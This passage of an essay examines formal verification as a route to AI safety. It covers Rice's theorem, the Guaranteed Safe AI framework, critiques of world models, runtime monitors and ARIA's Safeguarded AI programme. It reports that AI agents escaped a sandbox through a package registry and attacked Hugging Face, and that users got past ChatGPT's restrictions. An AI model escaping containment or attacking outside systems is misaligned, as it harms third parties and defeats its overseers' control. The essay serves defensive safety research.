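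Sending a payment is an event during a run, not part of the function a program computes, so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, use the same kind of argument to prove the corresponding result for safety directly. They also show that any automated search for attacks that always stops, even one that uses AI, finds no attack on infinitely many unsafe programs. A better model finds more attacks, but its failure to find one never proves that none exists.

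Strictly speaking, these results are about machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle someone could check them all. In practice there are too many, since a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits.

Properties of a particular program can still be proved. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, including deliberately awkward ones like `suspect`, but programmers don't have to write a payment monitor that way. The function `handle` checks each amount before it pays, and the proof that it never pays more than 40 takes a few lines.

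The hardware only has to check the proof that comes with a program and refuse to run programs without one. It doesn't have to decide whether a program is safe. This will exclude some safe programs, including some whose safety can't be proved in the chosen logic. For example, if `p` searches for a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, `suspect` may well be safe, but nobody can currently prove it. Kang and Kim conclude that developers should design a system from the start so that its safety can be proved. Cedar's designers did this for termination by leaving loops out of the language.

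For a safety proof, the logic also needs only to be consistent, while many other theorems require more of it. If the theorem "no payment above 40 goes out" were false, some input would lead to a larger payment after a finite number of steps. The logic could then prove the theorem false by following that run step by step, so a logic that also proved the theorem true would be inconsistent.

### A model of the world

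Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, address the step from programs to consequences. They propose a family of methods with three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces evidence, such as a proof, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

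The world model is necessary because many important requirements are about outcomes. A payment of 30 is an output, but whether it harms someone depends on who receives it and what they do next. Verifying that an AI system never harms anyone requires definitions of harm and of causing harm, and a model that predicts which actions lead to it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that these definitions are difficult, though theoretical proposals exist.

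A guarantee may be a proof for every input, a proved upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a limit with more computation, so it does not always require certainty.

One argument against relying on tests is that an adversary may find failures that the testers missed. OpenAI's testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its restrictions within a day of its release. Relying on tests also assumes that future conditions will resemble the test conditions. A self-driving car may have a clean record over a million miles, but that record is a poor guide to the next million if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

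### The objection that the difficulty has only moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular property-based testing tool, disputes much of this in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that the world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would prefer researchers to spend that time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He thinks proving that DNA is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because scientists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

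Hatfield-Dodds also considers neural networks far too large to verify. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, and a proof that treats its rounded numbers as exact may not apply to the real model. Tegmark and Omohundro partly agree. They expect verified systems to consist mostly of ordinary code, which AI would write or extract from neural networks. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code can match machine learning at the tasks it does best. If he is right, competitive pressure will keep neural networks in use, and addressing their risks will require other methods. He still supports formal verification as one method among several.

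Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* raises related objections, and *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies to it. One of his examples is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers verified that certain internal errors would not make the software fail, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. Dickson expects proofs about AI systems to have the same limit and to describe only simplified versions of the world. He adds that predictions need accurate data about the starting conditions, which may be impossible to collect for something as complicated as a human body.

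A wrong model can matter even for software alone. In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They escaped through a package registry, a service that supplied software to the sandbox. According to Kang and Kim, the tests of the sandbox had treated the registry only as a way to fetch packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other computers. A proof based on the same assumption would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

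### Replies to the objection

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees are about a model. But a model can be correct without being exact. A model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 degrees or 45. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation because it allows everything that can happen in reality and possibly more. A proof that covers every possibility in the model therefore covers reality too. The model doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions, because it can represent an unknown value as a range.

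The steering example from Vehicle works this way, because its model doesn't predict the wind and only limits each change to 1 unit.

The post describes two further defences for cases where the model is wrong. A runtime monitor can compare observations with the model's predictions and switch to a more cautious controller when the two don't match. The system can also limit how far ahead each guarantee has to reach. In one design, an advanced controller stays in control only while a simple backup could still bring the system to safety, so the verifier has to look only a few steps ahead. For the car, it would check that the backup could still keep it on the road after those steps.

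Dickson complains that guarantees about complex systems would really be estimates. The post answers that there are useful intermediate cases, such as a proof that the chance of overheating is at most 1%. This is a reasonable reply, but such a proof takes the model's probabilities as given. If the model underestimates how often a cooling pump fails, the 1% figure is wrong even if the proof is sound.

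These replies work best when the model's assumptions are few and measurable, and when a problem develops slowly enough for the backup to act. A sensor can detect a gust of more than 1 unit, and the car can brake. A runtime monitor would be much less useful after a laboratory had released a dangerous virus, because there would be no cautious controller to switch to.

### What ARIA's programme does now

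The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple set up to develop these ideas. Its original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. That demonstration was meant to build support for a rule that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper that verifies its outputs.

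In an interview in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the programme no longer needed to fund specialized models because AI models were improving faster than he had expected. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, with Dalrymple as technical advisor. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical processes, and gave priority to cybersecurity. Projects from the first round continue. In the May 2026 programme thesis, also in *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become "less likely".

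ARIA's stated reasons for the change are the speed of AI progress, the wide availability of powerful models and the political outlook. It does not say that the critics were right about world models, and it still intends to move on to physical systems as its tools improve. But the change favours problems where the world is easier to model correctly and where there is better evidence that verification works. Ammann cites an earlier American research programme in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter.

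Her thesis also treats two of the critics' concerns as open research problems. One is that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still examine. The other is that anyone who receives a proof from another organization needs evidence that it describes the system they are using.

### A narrow claim and a broad one

The disagreement changes with what someone wants to prove. The table compares the claim that a system never sends a payment above 40 with the claim that it causes no harm.

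| | No payment above 40 is sent | The system causes no harm |
|---|---|---|
| The specification must define | A payment, its amount and its currency | Harm, and what counts as causing it |
| The world model must include | Every route by which the system can send money | Everyone its actions could affect, and how they might respond |
| Someone can check the model by | Comparing the bank's records with the monitor's log | Investigating harm afterwards, if anyone notices it |

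For the narrow claim, the proof about `handle` makes the most cautious possible assumption about the AI, which is that the agent may propose any amount at any time, so nobody has to predict the agent's behaviour or verify its neural network. The remaining assumptions are about the systems around the agent, and a developer can often make them true. If the agent could also pay through a browser logged in to the bank, the developer can remove that access and give the bank password only to the monitor. The bank can enforce the same limit as a second barrier. A test payment can reveal whether the service counts in pounds while the policy counts in pence, which would turn a limit of 40 pence into £40.

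Tegmark and Omohundro's argument largely succeeds here. A more intelligent agent cannot make `handle` approve 70. It can only look for a fault in the code around the proof or in one of the assumptions, and there are few enough of these to list and test.

The broad claim is much harder, even for the same monitor. A payment of 30 can go to a fraudster, and refusing one can leave a patient without medicine. A sound model has to include everything the recipient might do with the money, and for almost any payment some of those possibilities end in harm, so the verifier rejects nearly everything. If the modeller leaves out the unlikely possibilities, the system becomes useful again, but the guarantee depends on the modeller's judgement about people. For this claim, the objection that the difficulty has moved into the world model is correct, and a cautious model does not remove that difficulty.

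Many practical claims are in between. A DNA synthesis machine could carry a proof that it never produces a sequence on a given list of dangerous ones. The proof would need no theory of human biology, because biologists would have decided which sequences were dangerous when they compiled the list. But it would not cover a dangerous sequence that nobody had thought to include.

A developer can prove several such claims about one system, for example that it sends no large payments, contacts no unknown recipients and never reads medical records. Each proof removes a specific way to cause harm. People who know the system and its users have to judge whether the claims cover enough of these ways, because that depends on facts about the world outside the proofs.
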